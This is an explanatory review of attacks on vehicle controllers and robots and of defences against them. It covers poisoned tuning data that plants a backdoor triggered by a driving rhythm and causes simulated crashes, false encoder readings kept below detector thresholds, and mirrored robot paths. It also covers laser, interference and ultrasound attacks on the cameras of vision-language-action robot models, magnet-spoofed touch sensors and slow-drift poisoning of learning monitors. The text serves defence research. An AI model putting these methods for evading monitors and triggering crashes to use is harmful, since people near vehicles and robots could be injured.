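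The algorithm selects values only once, at the start, because searching all possible combinations would take far too long. But each value's influence can change as the data change, so a better selection may exist, and an attacker who searched longer might do more damage than the paper reports. The computation took 5 to 10 seconds for the LQR controllers, compared with about 5 to 7 minutes when the program estimated each value's effect by trial and error on a single thread.

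None of the constraints requires the poisoned controller to drive like a clean one at other frequencies. Burbano and colleagues expect it to because the alterations are small and the peak is narrow, and their cars did not crash without the trigger. But a strong resonance usually affects ordinary driving too. If the leader suddenly speeds up by 10 km/h, car A in the example overshoots the new speed by less than 0.2 km/h, while car B overshoots it by 5 km/h. An engineer who tests the controller with a sudden change of speed would notice the larger overshoot.

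### Crashes in simulation

The cruise control tests placed three cars in one lane in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker drives at the front, speeding up and slowing down at the trigger frequency. An uninvolved car with a clean cruise controller follows and copies these speed changes, passing the rhythm on to the victim at the back. The attack succeeds if the victim hits the uninvolved car. The attacker's car stays out of the collision and can drive away.

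Burbano and colleagues ran 140 simulations at speeds of 72, 88 and 104 km/h and following distances of 15 and 20 m. They also tested the same trigger on clean controllers.

| Victim's controller | Attacker's maximum acceleration | Attack success rate, clean | Attack success rate, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 0% | 33% |
| PID | 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| LQR | 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 0% | 78% |
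| LQR | 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

No run with a clean controller ended in a crash, which shows that the poisoning caused the crashes. The difference in crash rates between the two controller types is consistent with their peak gains, which were 3.3 dB (a factor of 1.5) for the poisoned PID controller and 14.31 dB (a factor of 5.2) for the poisoned LQR controller. When the attacker drove more aggressively, even a factor of 1.5 was enough to cause a crash in every run.

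In one run, at 72 km/h with the LQR controller, the delay did as much harm as the gain. The victim was still braking after the cars ahead had begun to accelerate. The victim then sped up to 100 km/h while they were slowing down again, and hit the uninvolved car at a relative speed of 19 km/h.

The attacker does not have to drive precisely. Random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² in the attacker's acceleration did not change the number of crashes, and 60% of the crashes still occurred with errors of up to 1 m/s². The attack only needs enough of the movement to be at the trigger frequency. This tolerance could also work against the attacker, because stop-and-go traffic might match that frequency by chance and expose the fault early, though the tests did not cover that case.

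For lane keeping, the trigger is a series of patches on the road that make the measured position in the lane swing from side to side. (A later section covers backdoors in the lane detector itself.) Burbano and colleagues measured how far the car crossed the lane marking, as a percentage of the car's width. The car with the poisoned PID controller crossed by 62%, or about 1.3 m, and the one with the poisoned LQR controller by 43%, or 0.9 m. The clean cars' figure of 0% is less informative here than in the cruise tests, because Burbano and colleagues had set the disturbance to a strength at which a clean car would only just touch the marking.

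### Small robot cars and an automated search

Burbano and colleagues repeated the cruise attack with two small robot cars in a laboratory. The victim drove at 1 m/s and measured its distance to the attacker with a LiDAR, a laser range sensor. With the poisoned controller, the victim crashed in 50% of the trials when the attacker varied its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, and in all of them when the limit was 0.5 or 0.75 m/s. It never crashed with the clean controller.

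These results show that the resonance persists with real sensors and motors, but they come from few trials. Burbano and colleagues tested four following distances and ran three trials per attack, so each percentage is probably based on about a dozen trials. The tests also had no car between attacker and victim, so they don't show that a real uninvolved car would pass on the rhythm.

To see whether a safety test would find the fault, they used Acero, a program that searches for manoeuvres by one car that make another crash. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Acero found 219 attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware, two driving systems. In 30 runs and more than 15 hours on each poisoned controller, it found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller.

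Acero failed because at each time step it chooses the action that most reduces the time to collision, whereas the trigger requires the attacker to let the gap recover for a while before closing it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that other methods would struggle to find the backdoor. An engineer with a model of the car can calculate the H∞ norm, and a peak of 14.31 dB in a cruise controller would stand out. A test driver without a model could speed up and slow down the car ahead at different frequencies and measure how strongly the following car responds.

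### Poison rate against poison size

Burbano and colleagues also varied the two limits on the alterations, poison rate and poison size, for the lane-keeping LQR controller. The poison rate is the share of individual values altered, counting commands and measurements together. This controller uses two measurements and one command per time step, so altering 10% of the values affects between 10% and 30% of the time steps. The poison size is a share of the largest value in the dataset.

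| Largest change to a value | 10% of values altered | 50% of values altered | 100% of values altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.03 dB (×1.13) | 9.43 dB (×2.96) | 10.92 dB (×3.52) |
| 0.1% | 7.96 dB (×2.50) | 11.79 dB (×3.89) | 14.00 dB (×5.01) |

Without poisoning, the peak gain is 0 dB. An attacker who alters 10% of the values barely raises it with the smaller alterations, but raises it by a factor of 2.5 with the larger ones. An attacker limited to the smaller alterations can compensate by altering half of the values.

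Multiplying the rate by the size gives a rough measure of the total alteration, and the six gains rise in order of this product. For example, the product for altering 10% of the values by up to 0.1% is half that for altering 50% by up to 0.04%, and the gain is slightly lower. Except for the weakest attack, each doubling of the product adds about 1.5 to 2.2 dB to the gain. This suggests that an attacker could get around a defence that limits only the rate or only the size, though six results from one simulated system don't establish a rule.

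The same absolute limit applies to every value, whatever its unit, so changes that look tiny can be relatively large for small values. If the largest value in the data were a position of 1 m, a limit of 0.1% would allow changes of up to 0.001 in every column. That is negligible for the position but at least 2% of a steering angle that never exceeds 0.05 radians.

Keeping the changes small doesn't necessarily hide the poison, as Russo's tests also showed. Tsuboi and colleagues tested an earlier gradient attack of the same general kind on noise-free data. Changes of at most 1% produced an anomaly score of about 3,000, compared with zero for clean data. The larger limit in the table is a tenth of that 1%, so the score here would be far lower, and measurement noise could hide it. Burbano and colleagues did not run this kind of statistical test on their poisoned recordings.

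Burbano and colleagues report the 7.96 dB gain inconsistently. In their comparison of rates and sizes, they give it for the lane-keeping LQR controller at a rate of 10% and describe it as the same as in their main experiments. But in their comparison of defences, they give 7.96 dB for the lane-keeping PID controller and 5.44 dB for the unprotected LQR controller, which is a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.5.

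The driving test doesn't settle which is right, because its ratio of 2.2 lies between the two. The clean car moved 0.755 m from the middle of its lane, and the car with the poisoned LQR controller moved about 1.65 m. The accompanying software, *BADControl* (2025), is public, so others can check. The secartifacts list of reviewed research software marks it as available, but not as functional or as having reproduced the results.

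### Regularisation

The simpler of the two defences that Burbano and colleagues tested is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the tuning problem to discourage extreme solutions. For the PID controller, the penalty is

λ(Kp² + Ki² + Kd²)

where the three K's are the controller's gains and λ is the weight of the penalty. Large gains become expensive, so the alterations can no longer push the controller as easily towards a sharp resonance.

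| Poisoned controller | Peak gain without regularisation | Peak gain with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 3.3 dB (×1.46) | 0.93 dB (×1.11) |
| Cruise control, LQR | 14.31 dB (×5.19) | 14.31 dB (×5.19) |
| Lane keeping, PID | 7.96 dB (×2.50) | 3.67 dB (×1.53) |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 5.44 dB (×1.87) | 0 dB (×1.00) |

The LQR method builds the controller from a weighted combination of the recorded samples, and the penalty acts on these weights rather than on the finished gains. As λ grows, the controller approaches the one obtained by fitting a model with least squares and calculating the LQR gains from it. But that model is fitted to the same poisoned recordings, so the resonance can survive even an extreme penalty. The resonance persisted in the cruise controller, while the lane controller returned to 0 dB.

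These figures are a best case for the defender, because Burbano and colleagues tried regularisation weights from 0.01 to 100 and reported the lowest peak gain they found. A very large λ pushes all three PID gains towards zero, which prevents amplification but also leaves the controller unable to keep a safe distance.

### Robust optimisation

For LQR controllers, Burbano and colleagues therefore propose a defence that limits the peak gain itself. If no value has changed by more than ε, the true recording must be somewhere close to the one the engineer received. The engineer doesn't know where, and so looks for a controller that is safe for every possible recording within that distance:

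minimise cost(K), subject to ‖G‖∞ < γ for every recording within ε

The engineer chooses γ, the highest acceptable gain. The true recording is among those covered, so the guarantee also holds for the real car.

Written this way, the problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each possible recording. A theorem called the matrix S-lemma reduces them to one. In its simplest version, g and h are quadratic functions, and g(x) must be positive or zero wherever h(x) is. It is enough to find a number ν ≥ 0 for which g(x) − νh(x) is never negative, because g(x) is then at least νh(x). By the lemma, under mild conditions, such a number always exists if the requirement holds, so searching for ν misses no valid case. In the controller problem, h describes the machines that could have produced the data, g describes those that stay below the gain limit, and x is the machine's unknown coefficients.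 Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, proved the version that the defence needs.

When Burbano and colleagues applied the defence to poisoned cruise data, the controller's frequency response stayed very close to that of the original, unpoisoned controller. They also report that the attacker could not cause a crash in several simulations, but do not say how many.

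The guarantee holds only if the car behaves linearly, the recordings contain all of its state variables, and the engineer knows an ε that the attacker's changes did not exceed. Because of the limits that Shinohara and colleagues proved, the engineer has to get a safe ε from outside the poisoned data, for instance from an independent sensor whose recordings the attacker could not reach.

The engineer also can't choose a very large ε to be safe, because Kaminaga and Sasahara show that the problem has no solution if the recorded signals are too weak compared with the permitted alterations. The signals have to vary enough in every combination of states and commands, not just on average. The calculation also makes the problem somewhat harder than necessary, because it replaces the limit on each value with a limit on the alterations as a whole. For a recording of 100 steps with two states and one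 command, this looser limit allows a single value to be wrong by about 22 times ε. The defender may therefore have to accept a slower controller to protect against attacks that the original limit rules out.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a model of the vehicle and must know the manufacturer's tuning method to place the resonance. The attack by Digge and colleagues needs only the recorded states and commands, but it aims to cause instability, which doesn't require knowing any frequency. The model may be easier to obtain than the tuning method. Burbano and colleagues fitted their model to recorded test runs, and an attacker who can alter a manufacturer's log can usually read it too. The log may not contain the tuning method, which includes settings such as the penalty weight.

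Months later, the attacker also needs to influence what the car's sensors measure. On a public road, the attacker can do this with another car or patches on the asphalt, though a separate safety system might still intervene. Burbano and colleagues left run-time checks such as anomaly detection to future work. They expect the same poisoning to work on industrial robots, but in a closed factory the attacker would have to create the oscillation by interfering with the robot's own sensors while it runs.

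## False encoder and camera readings while the robot is running

The backdoor attack on the cruise controller works only if an attacker poisons the controller's tuning data and later supplies the trigger. Run-time interference can misdirect a robot even if engineers tuned its controller correctly and trained its policy on clean data.

### A constant offset under integral action

Take a joint with a target of 90° and a load that pulls it down by 1° at each step. If the controller moves the joint by half the reported error, the joint comes to rest 2° below the target, where the command exactly balances the load. Many controllers avoid this with integral action, which adds up all past errors and includes the sum in the command:

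uₜ = k·eₜ + m·(e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ)

Here e is the difference between the target and the encoder reading, and k and m are constants. The sum keeps changing as long as e is not zero, so the joint can only come to rest where e is zero. That position is 90° with an accurate encoder, however heavy the load, but 85° if the encoder reads 5° too high, as in the earlier example.

The reported error is therefore useless as a warning. A better detector predicts each reading from the command and a running estimate of the joint's position, and raises an alarm if the reading is too far from the prediction. It also has to correct the estimate after each reading, or small prediction errors would build up. If it moves the estimate halfway towards each new reading, the 5° offset makes the reading differ from the prediction by 5° at first, then 2.5°, then 1.25°, and less than 0.1° six steps after the start. From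 then on, the readings match those of a healthy joint at 90°, so only the initial jump could have set off the alarm.

An attacker can avoid the jump too. If the offset grows by 0.1° per step, it reaches 5° after 50 steps, but the difference between reading and prediction never exceeds 0.2°. (A detector that keeps retraining on recent data can even learn to accept a slow drift as normal, which a later section covers.)

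The detector gradually stops picking up the offset only because this joint has no preferred position, so the same command moves it by the same amount from 85° as from 90°. If a spring pulled the joint a fifth of the way back to zero at each step, holding it at 85° would take a smaller command than holding it at 90°. The predictions would stay wrong by about 1.7° for as long as the offset lasted.

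### A robot arm that leaves its post

Many robot arms have no preferred position because their software calculates and cancels the effects of gravity and of the other joints' motion, so that each joint accelerates exactly as commanded. Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2026), in *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence*, show how an attacker can exploit this. The weakness comes from the arm, where acceleration adds up to velocity and velocity adds up to position, so it exists even though their controller has no integral action.

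The simulated arm had six joints and a total length of 3 m, and it had to hold its hand still. The attacker knew everything about the arm, the controller and the detector. They could add any value to the encoder readings but could not change the commands. Every 3 milliseconds, the attacker calculated the change in the false readings that would best push the hand along a chosen path without setting off an alarm.

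The detector was a chi-squared test, a standard method in industry. It takes the difference between each joint's reading and its predicted value, weights the differences by the normal noise, and adds up their squares. In normal operation the result averages 6, one for each joint. The detector sums the last 100 results, which normally total about 600, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 779. The attacker stayed below this threshold by keeping each result under 7.79.

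Gualandi and Papadopoulos set this threshold to give one false alarm per million readings, which they say is one every 0.95 years. But at 3 milliseconds per reading, a million readings take only 50 minutes. The detector was therefore far more sensitive than they state, yet it never raised an alarm during the attack.

| | No defence | Detector only | Detector and active defence |
|---|---|---|---|
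| Largest distance from the attacker's path | 0.05 m | 0.28 m | 2.21 m |
| Largest distance from the correct position | 3.58 m | 3.68 m | 1.50 m |
| Average size of the commands | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

With only the detector in place, the hand moved more than 3.5 m while the readings showed it close to its post. Anyone in the room would have seen the movement, but the detector used only the readings.

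The active defence in the last column adds a second prediction that ignores the sensors. It starts from the current estimate and then only adds up the effects of the commands. If the commands should have moved the arm by a metre and the encoders report no movement, the two predictions drift apart, and a score s measures how far. The defence then weakens every command by the factor

f(s) = exp(−(s/120)⁸)

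In normal operation, the score exceeds 51 for about one reading in a million, and at 51 the commands still keep 99.9% of their strength. They keep about 80% at a score of 100 and only 0.3% at 150. The attacker depends on the controller's commands to move the arm, so false readings soon move it less as they get larger.

The defence more than halved the displacement, but the remaining 1.5 m is still half the arm's length. The simulated arm also matched its model exactly apart from random noise. On a real arm, a prediction from commands alone becomes less accurate over time, so the defence has to reset it regularly to the estimate from the sensors. A reset during an attack sets the prediction to the false position and returns the score to zero.

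Weakening the commands also can't stop an arm that is already moving. In *Active Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks in Robotic Manipulators*, Gualandi, Larsson and Papadopoulos therefore apply artificial friction that grows with the score instead. They simulated a seven-joint Kinova arm and measured the root-mean-square distance of the hand from its correct position. The distance was 0.58 m both without a defence and with the chi-squared detector alone, and 0.27 m with the friction.

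A further measure, changing the arm's pose, lowered it to 0.19 m. This arm can change its pose while keeping its hand still because it has more joints than it needs to position the hand. The defence searches for a pose in which the joints have to turn further to move the hand in the suspected direction of attack, so the attacker has to falsify the readings more. Even without an attack, the change of pose raised the average mechanical power in the simulation to more than ten times its usual value, although the hand stayed accurate to within a millimetre.

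### Mirrored and shrunken paths

A prediction based on the commands helps only if the robot receives the commands that the controller sent. Ueda and Kwon (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation*, consider a two-wheeled robot steered by a remote computer. An attacker on the connection between the two alters both the commands sent to the robot and the positions sent back.

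The robot's motion follows three equations. With forward speed v, turning rate ω and heading θ, its position (x, y) changes at the rates

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω

If the robot starts at the origin with a heading of zero and the attacker reverses the sign of every turning command, the robot drives the mirror image of the intended path. The attacker then reverses the signs of y and θ in the reports, which mirrors the path back. The altered values still satisfy the equations because cos(−θ) = cos θ and sin(−θ) = −sin θ. The controller receives exactly the reports it would get from a robot on the correct path.

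An attacker can hide a change in the path's size in the same way. If the robot receives only half of each forward speed, it drives a half-size copy of its path, and doubling the reported distances from the start hides the change. The attacker can't scale the heading this way, because halving an angle doesn't halve its cosine. Ueda and Kwon prove that if the attacker can only multiply the values by constants and add constants, mirroring, scaling and their combination are the only attacks that stay perfectly hidden. The reversed sign that Tsuboi and colleagues found in tuning data relies on a similar symmetry.

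In the experiment, a TurtleBot 3 followed a wavy path at about 0.02 m/s. Under the scaling attack, its speed fell to 0.01 m/s, and under the reflection attack, it turned left where it should have turned right. An overhead camera recorded the wrong paths, but the controller's calculated errors looked the same as without an attack. The attacker needed to know the robot's starting position and heading and the general form of its equations, but not its wheel size, weight or controller settings.

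Ueda told the university's news service that designers traditionally build such symmetries into robots because they simplify control (Troha, 2026, *Georgia Tech Researchers Expose Hidden Cybersecurity Risk in Mobile Robots*). This makes the symmetries hard to remove from designs. Watermarking, which Russo suggested for tuning data, doesn't help either. If the controller adds a secret random pattern to its commands, the attack distorts the pattern on its way to the robot and restores it in the readings sent back.

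Ueda and Kwon propose a signature instead. The robot applies a secret formula to its true position and sends the result along with the position. The controller applies the same formula to the reported position and compares the two results. The formula must not have the symmetries of the motion. For example, x² + y² would be a bad choice, because mirroring leaves it unchanged and doubling all distances multiplies it by four. They use a fourth-degree polynomial with mixed terms, for which no simple correction exists.

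An attacker who collects enough positions and signatures can work out the formula by regression. This failed with 150 samples from the wavy path because the path covered too little of the floor. It worked much better with samples from a simulated spiral, where the error was 26% with 150 samples and about 6% with 1,000. Ueda and Kwon therefore advise changing the coefficients before each run. But a robot and a controller that share a secret could also use it to authenticate every message with ordinary cryptography, which regression would not break. Neither method helps if the attacker controls the robot's computer.

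### Lasers, interference and ultrasound against cameras

Encoder attacks usually require access to a network or a computer, but an attacker can disturb a camera from across the room. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six such attacks on cameras and two on microphones against four VLAs: OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ and π₀-fast.

The camera attacks affect different stages of the path from light to image:

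- Laser blinding saturates the image sensor.
- Light projection throws a false picture onto the scene or the lens.
- A flickering laser produces coloured stripes, because most cameras read out an image line by line.
- Electromagnetic interference on the camera's data cable either garbles the colours in strips or truncates the image, so that parts of different frames end up joined together.
- Ultrasound shakes the motion sensor of a camera with image stabilisation, which then blurs the picture by correcting for movement that never happened.

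One of the two microphone attacks masks the spoken instruction with noise, and the other adds a false instruction telling the robot not to move. Both also work without audible sound.

Lu and colleagues reproduced the effects of real attacks in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of tasks for robot arms. They recorded some of these effects themselves and took others from earlier research. The table shows success rates averaged over the four groups, with the camera attacks at the strongest of three settings.

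| Attack (simulated) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| Laser blinding | 0% | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Light projection | 39% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Laser colour stripes | 6% | 83% | 76% | 78% |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 46% | 96% | 93% | 84% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2% | 66% | 76% | 76% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 45% | 61% | 68% |
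| Noise over the instruction | 0% | 62% | 18% | 38% |
| False instruction | 47% | 2% | 78% | 86% |

Attacks that destroy the image do much more damage than attacks that add to it. Lu and colleagues attribute the robustness of the three newer models partly to their use of several cameras. They also suspect that π₀ and π₀-fast have memorised which movements belong to which scene. The microphone results support the idea that a model can infer the task from the scene. Without an intelligible instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of the tasks in a group where each scene has its own task, but only 10% in the group where one scene has several possible tasks.

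Success also falls further on long tasks than the averages show. With strong ultrasound blur, OpenVLA-OFT completed 91% of the tasks in the group that varies object positions, but 10% of the long tasks.

The attacks were far more effective on a real Franka arm picking up and placing a block. Without an attack, the four models succeeded in 33 of 40 trials. Under the six camera attacks, they succeeded in 12 of 240, and half of those successes came from π₀ under the electromagnetic colour-strip attack. The arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, grasped the wrong thing or moved erratically. These figures count any failure of the task, but failures were too rare in the clean trials for chance to explain the difference.

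Lu and colleagues' results only partly support the strong agreement they see between simulation and reality. Light projection hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ and π₀-fast in the simulator, but on the real arm the three models completed 2 of 30 trials. This may be because Lu and colleagues adapted the models to the real arm with only an hour of demonstrations. In any case, a good result in simulation is weak evidence that a VLA will withstand a real attack.

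Their defence is adversarial training. They trained the models further on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained simulated camera attacks of random type and strength. The attacks change the images and leave the recorded commands correct, so the model learns to do the right thing despite a bad image. OpenVLA, the weakest of the four models, had the most to gain:

| Attack on OpenVLA (simulated, medium strength) | Success rate before | Success rate after |
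|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 74% |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% |
| Light projection | 42% | 45% |
| Laser colour stripes | 24% | 68% |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 43% | 62% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4% | 16% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 44% |

OpenVLA-OFT also improved, from 68% to 97% under blur and from 75% to 93% under truncation. However, Lu and colleagues tested the defence against the six attacks they had trained with, so the results don't show whether it would work against a new one. They report no results for the strongest setting or the real arm, where a defence was most needed.

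### A magnet under a sticker

An attacker can falsify a touch sensor's readings without being present. In a magnetic touch sensor, pressure moves a magnet embedded in soft rubber, and small magnetometers underneath convert the change in the field into a force. The sensor subtracts neighbouring readings to remove outside fields. This works for a distant loudspeaker, whose field is nearly the same at all the magnetometers, but not for a tiny magnet a millimetre away, whose field varies between them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomTac*, hid magnets 0.5 mm thick under ordinary labels on the objects a robot would touch. A single magnet could add a false force of about 4.2 N, while their gripper was set to stop closing at 1.3 to 2 N. When the magnet raised the force reading, the gripper stopped too early and dropped a small box. When it lowered the reading, the gripper kept squeezing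 until it crushed the box, and a humanoid robot pushed over a vase that it should only have touched. The attack on the gripper succeeded in more than 95% of trials as long as the grip was within 8 mm of the planned spot. The attacker has to know the sensor model and tailor the magnetic label to it. *PhantomTac* covers only magnetic sensors, but *GhostTac* (2026) reports that electromagnetic interference affected all 15 touch sensors tested, from eight manufacturers.

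### Comparing one sensor with another

Interfering with one sensor leaves the robot's other sensors accurate. If an overhead camera measures the joint at 85° while the encoder reads 90°, the 5° difference remains for as long as the offset does. A detector that compares the two readings doesn't need a sudden jump when the offset begins, because it never corrects one reading towards the other.

The second measurement need not be as precise as the first. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking touch sensors against the current in the gripper's motor, which rises when the fingers press on something. A large force reading while the motor is idle would suggest a false contact, and high motor current with almost no force reading would suggest that a real contact is being hidden. They have not reported a test of this check.

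*ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that compares encoder readings with camera images on a real robotic assembly line. The paper addresses replay attacks, in which the attacker plays back encoder readings from an earlier, normal cycle while the robot does something else. These readings pass many tests because they were accurate when recorded. The Stuxnet attack on industrial equipment also showed operators a loop of normal readings.

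Their method first uses segmentation software to reduce each image from an overhead camera to the robot's silhouette. A regression model then estimates the joint angles from the silhouette. Finally, a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the normal differences between estimated and reported angles, determines whether the current difference is unusual. It accounts for errors persisting over time and being related across joints. The method learns only from normal cycles, so it needs no examples of attacks.

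In the tests, the replayed readings hid deviations of less than a centimetre at the robot's hand. On an arm with a reach of 1 m, turning the shoulder by about 0.6° moves the hand a centimetre. *ViSTR-GP* raised alarms earlier and more often than the three methods Aftabi and colleagues compared it with, and its advantage was greatest for the smallest deviations.

The comparison fails if the attacker falsifies both streams consistently, for example by replaying the video and the encoder readings of the same cycle. Aftabi and colleagues make this harder by using a camera that the robot controller does not control. A second camera on the same compromised computer would add little protection.

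An encoder fault can also corrupt the camera's estimate. The regression model learns from images paired with encoder readings, so if the encoder read 5° too high during those recordings, the model learns to add 5° to what the image shows. The two measurements then agree on the wrong angle, and the alarm goes off only when someone installs an accurate encoder. An engineer can prevent this by measuring a few poses by hand before recording.

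Even a correct alarm doesn't identify which sensor is false. With two sensors, the robot can stop, but it needs a third measurement to decide which sensor to trust. An attacker can exploit this by blinding the camera with a laser. Stopping the robot halts production, but letting it run without the camera leaves the encoders unchecked.

### When the false signal ends

Once the 5° offset disappears, the encoder reports the joint's true angle of 85°, and integral action drives the joint back to 90°. Likewise, a VLA needs no retraining after the interference stops, whereas one trained on poisoned data does.

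The exception is a robot whose log becomes training data. During the offset, the log shows a joint at 90° with no error, while the camera images show it at 85°. A policy that learns from both will learn to associate the images with the wrong angle. Logs from camera attacks can be worse because they pair corrupted images with the commands of a policy that the attack had already misled. Training on those logs could teach the robot to repeat its mistakes, whereas the adversarial training by Lu and colleagues paired corrupted images with correct commands. A team that stores the result of the sensor comparison with every frame can exclude the affected frames from training.

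## Slow drift in systems that keep learning

Some robots and monitors keep learning from incoming data so they can adjust to worn gears, stretched belts or new surroundings. An attacker who falsifies their readings needs no access to stored training data, because every reading the system accepts becomes training data. Many small errors can gradually change what the system treats as normal without raising the alarm that a large, sudden error would. This corruption can continue for as long as the system learns, unlike a growing offset in a fixed tuning dataset or a position error that builds up within one movement.

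### A running average that follows the drift

Take a robot carriage that slides along a rail and touches a mechanical stop once a minute. The stop doesn't move, so the encoder should report the same position each time. A monitor keeps a running average m of these readings x, with an update weight of 0.01:

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + 0.01(xₜ − mₜ)

It raises an alarm when a reading differs from the average by more than 2 mm. If the encoder suddenly reads 20 mm too high, the alarm goes off at once.

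Now suppose that the attacker increases the error by only c mm per reading. The gap g between reading and average follows

gₜ₊₁ = 0.99gₜ + c

and stops growing at g = c/0.01. With a drift of 0.02 mm per sample, the gap approaches 2 mm but never exceeds it. After 1,000 samples, or about 17 hours, the encoder reads 20 mm too high and the average has risen by 18 mm, all without an alarm. The carriage now stops 20 mm short of every position the controller sends it to. Real readings are noisy, so a careful attacker would leave a margin. At 0.01 mm per sample the gap settles at 1 mm, and the same error takes 2,000 samples.

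The corrupted average also hinders recovery after the attack. When the attacker stops, the first accurate reading is 18 mm from the average and sets off the alarm, as if the healthy encoder were faulty. If the monitor excludes readings that set off the alarm from its average, it will reject accurate readings indefinitely. If it includes them, it recovers after about 220 samples, but it would also stop flagging a sudden 20 mm error after about 230 alarms.

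Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the fastest attack on monitors of this kind. The attacker places every reading exactly at the alarm limit. Each reading then moves the average by 1/n of that limit, where n is the number of readings the average effectively covers. In the example, n is 100 and the encoder error reaches 20 mm after 900 samples. Kloft and Laskov also examined monitors that store n readings and, when a new one arrives, drop the oldest, a random one or the one nearest to the new reading. None of these rules did more than slow the attack.

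A monitor that never forgets is much harder to move. If it starts with n clean readings, i poisoned ones can shift its average by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

times the alarm limit. In the example, the attacker would need at least 810,000 readings, which takes about a year and a half. But each new reading counts for less than the one before, so the monitor also loses its ability to follow real changes.

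### Fixed references and real wear

A fixed reference restores detection even if the monitor forgets old readings. Suppose a technician measures the position of the stop with a gauge at installation, and the monitor also raises an alarm when a reading is more than 5 mm from that value. The drift of 0.02 mm per sample triggers this alarm after about 250 samples. An alarm on a total change of 5 mm in the average also works, but takes about 350 samples because the average lags behind the readings.

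If belt stretch moves the reading by up to 1 mm a month, the fixed 5 mm limit can cause a false alarm after five months, and someone then has to set a new reference. If the technician copies the current average, an attacker can falsify the position by roughly another 5 mm after each reset. A new gauge measurement prevents this but interrupts production. Widening the limit to 15 mm would postpone the false alarm to the fifteenth month, but would let an attacker falsify the position by up to 15 mm.

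The monitor could also limit how fast the average changes. A limit of 2 mm a month allows twice the expected wear, and the attacker then needs about nine months instead of 17 hours to reach 20 mm. The fixed reference would still be necessary to stop an attack that slow.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that a common class of methods cannot always tell wear from poison using the readings alone. These methods learn a series of tasks, with a penalty on each update for moving too far from the previous model. If an attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks and shifts the data consistently, in some cases no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges to the right answer, because the poison looks the same as a real change in the tasks. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use outside information, such as a gauge measurement.

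Rare attacks are easier to find. Hu and Duan's defence compares the two latest updates in a way that cancels the influence of earlier ones. Otherwise, as with the running average, an undetected attack can make a later, correct update look suspicious. If the comparison gives an unusually high score, the system discards both updates. In tests on image classifiers that learned 100 tasks in sequence, 10 of them poisoned, the defence detected every attack. It has no guarantee, however, when the attacker poisons every reading, as in the running-average example.

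The study also tested iCaRL, which mixes stored examples from old tasks with the new data. It withstood the rare, shifted attacks better than a method that only penalises change, because the attacker could not alter the stored examples. But it did significantly worse under frequent attacks with carefully chosen noise, so storing clean data doesn't protect against every attack.

### When a slightly stronger attack breaks the learner

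The running average moves in proportion to the poison, but a system that makes yes-or-no decisions can fail abruptly. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analysed this with a teacher-student model, a standard simplification in the theory of learning. The teacher supplies inputs with correct labels, and the student learns from them batch by batch, using each batch once. An attacker in between moves every label part of the way towards a false one:

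y′ = (1 − a)y + a·y*

Here y is the correct label, y* is the label the attacker wants the student to learn, and a is how far the attacker moves it. (The running average is the simplest student of this type, with the encoder reading as its label.)

The attacker wants the student to learn the false labels but also wants to keep the alterations small. A constant C sets the price of an alteration, so 1/C measures the strength of the attack. With very large batches, a linear student settles a fraction a of the way from the correct answers to the false ones. The attacker's total cost is then proportional to

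(1 − a)² + Ca²

which is lowest at a = 1/(1 + C). A stronger attack therefore moves the student's answers smoothly.

The student's accuracy behaves differently. Suppose the sign of the student's output determines which of two classes it predicts, and the attacker always wants the opposite of the correct sign. The student's output is then 1 − 2a times the correct output.

| Attack strength (1/C) | How far the student moves (a) | Output as a share of the correct one | Accuracy |
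|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 5% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 52% | −5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 67% | −33% | 0% |

As the attack strength passes 1, the student goes from making every decision correctly to making every decision wrongly. Just before that point, its output is already close to zero, so a team that tracked only accuracy would get no warning, while one that tracked the size of the output would see the attack much earlier. On a robot, a decision such as whether to open the gripper could flip suddenly in this way. A continuous command such as a joint angle would become wrong gradually, as the second column shows.

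Small batches help an attacker who plans only one step ahead. At C = 1, the student moves 50% of the way with very large batches, 55% with batches of ten and 75% when it learns from one sample at a time. This is because the attacker can tailor the alteration to a single sample instead of finding one that suits a whole batch. If the attacker can alter every label individually, the student moves 75% of the way at any batch size.

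Clean data in the same batch weaken the attack. If the attacker can alter only 10% of the labels in each large batch, the student moves 9% of the way at C = 1 instead of 50%. This assumes that the attacker doesn't compensate for the clean samples with larger alterations.

Margiotta and colleagues then attacked four image classifiers that had already learned from clean data. Two, a logistic regression and a small neural network, distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. The other two were larger pretrained networks that told cats from dogs, and only their last layer kept learning. Accuracy collapsed in all four once the attack passed a critical strength. In simulations with simpler learners, an attacker who planned one step ahead did nearly as well as one who knew all the future data.

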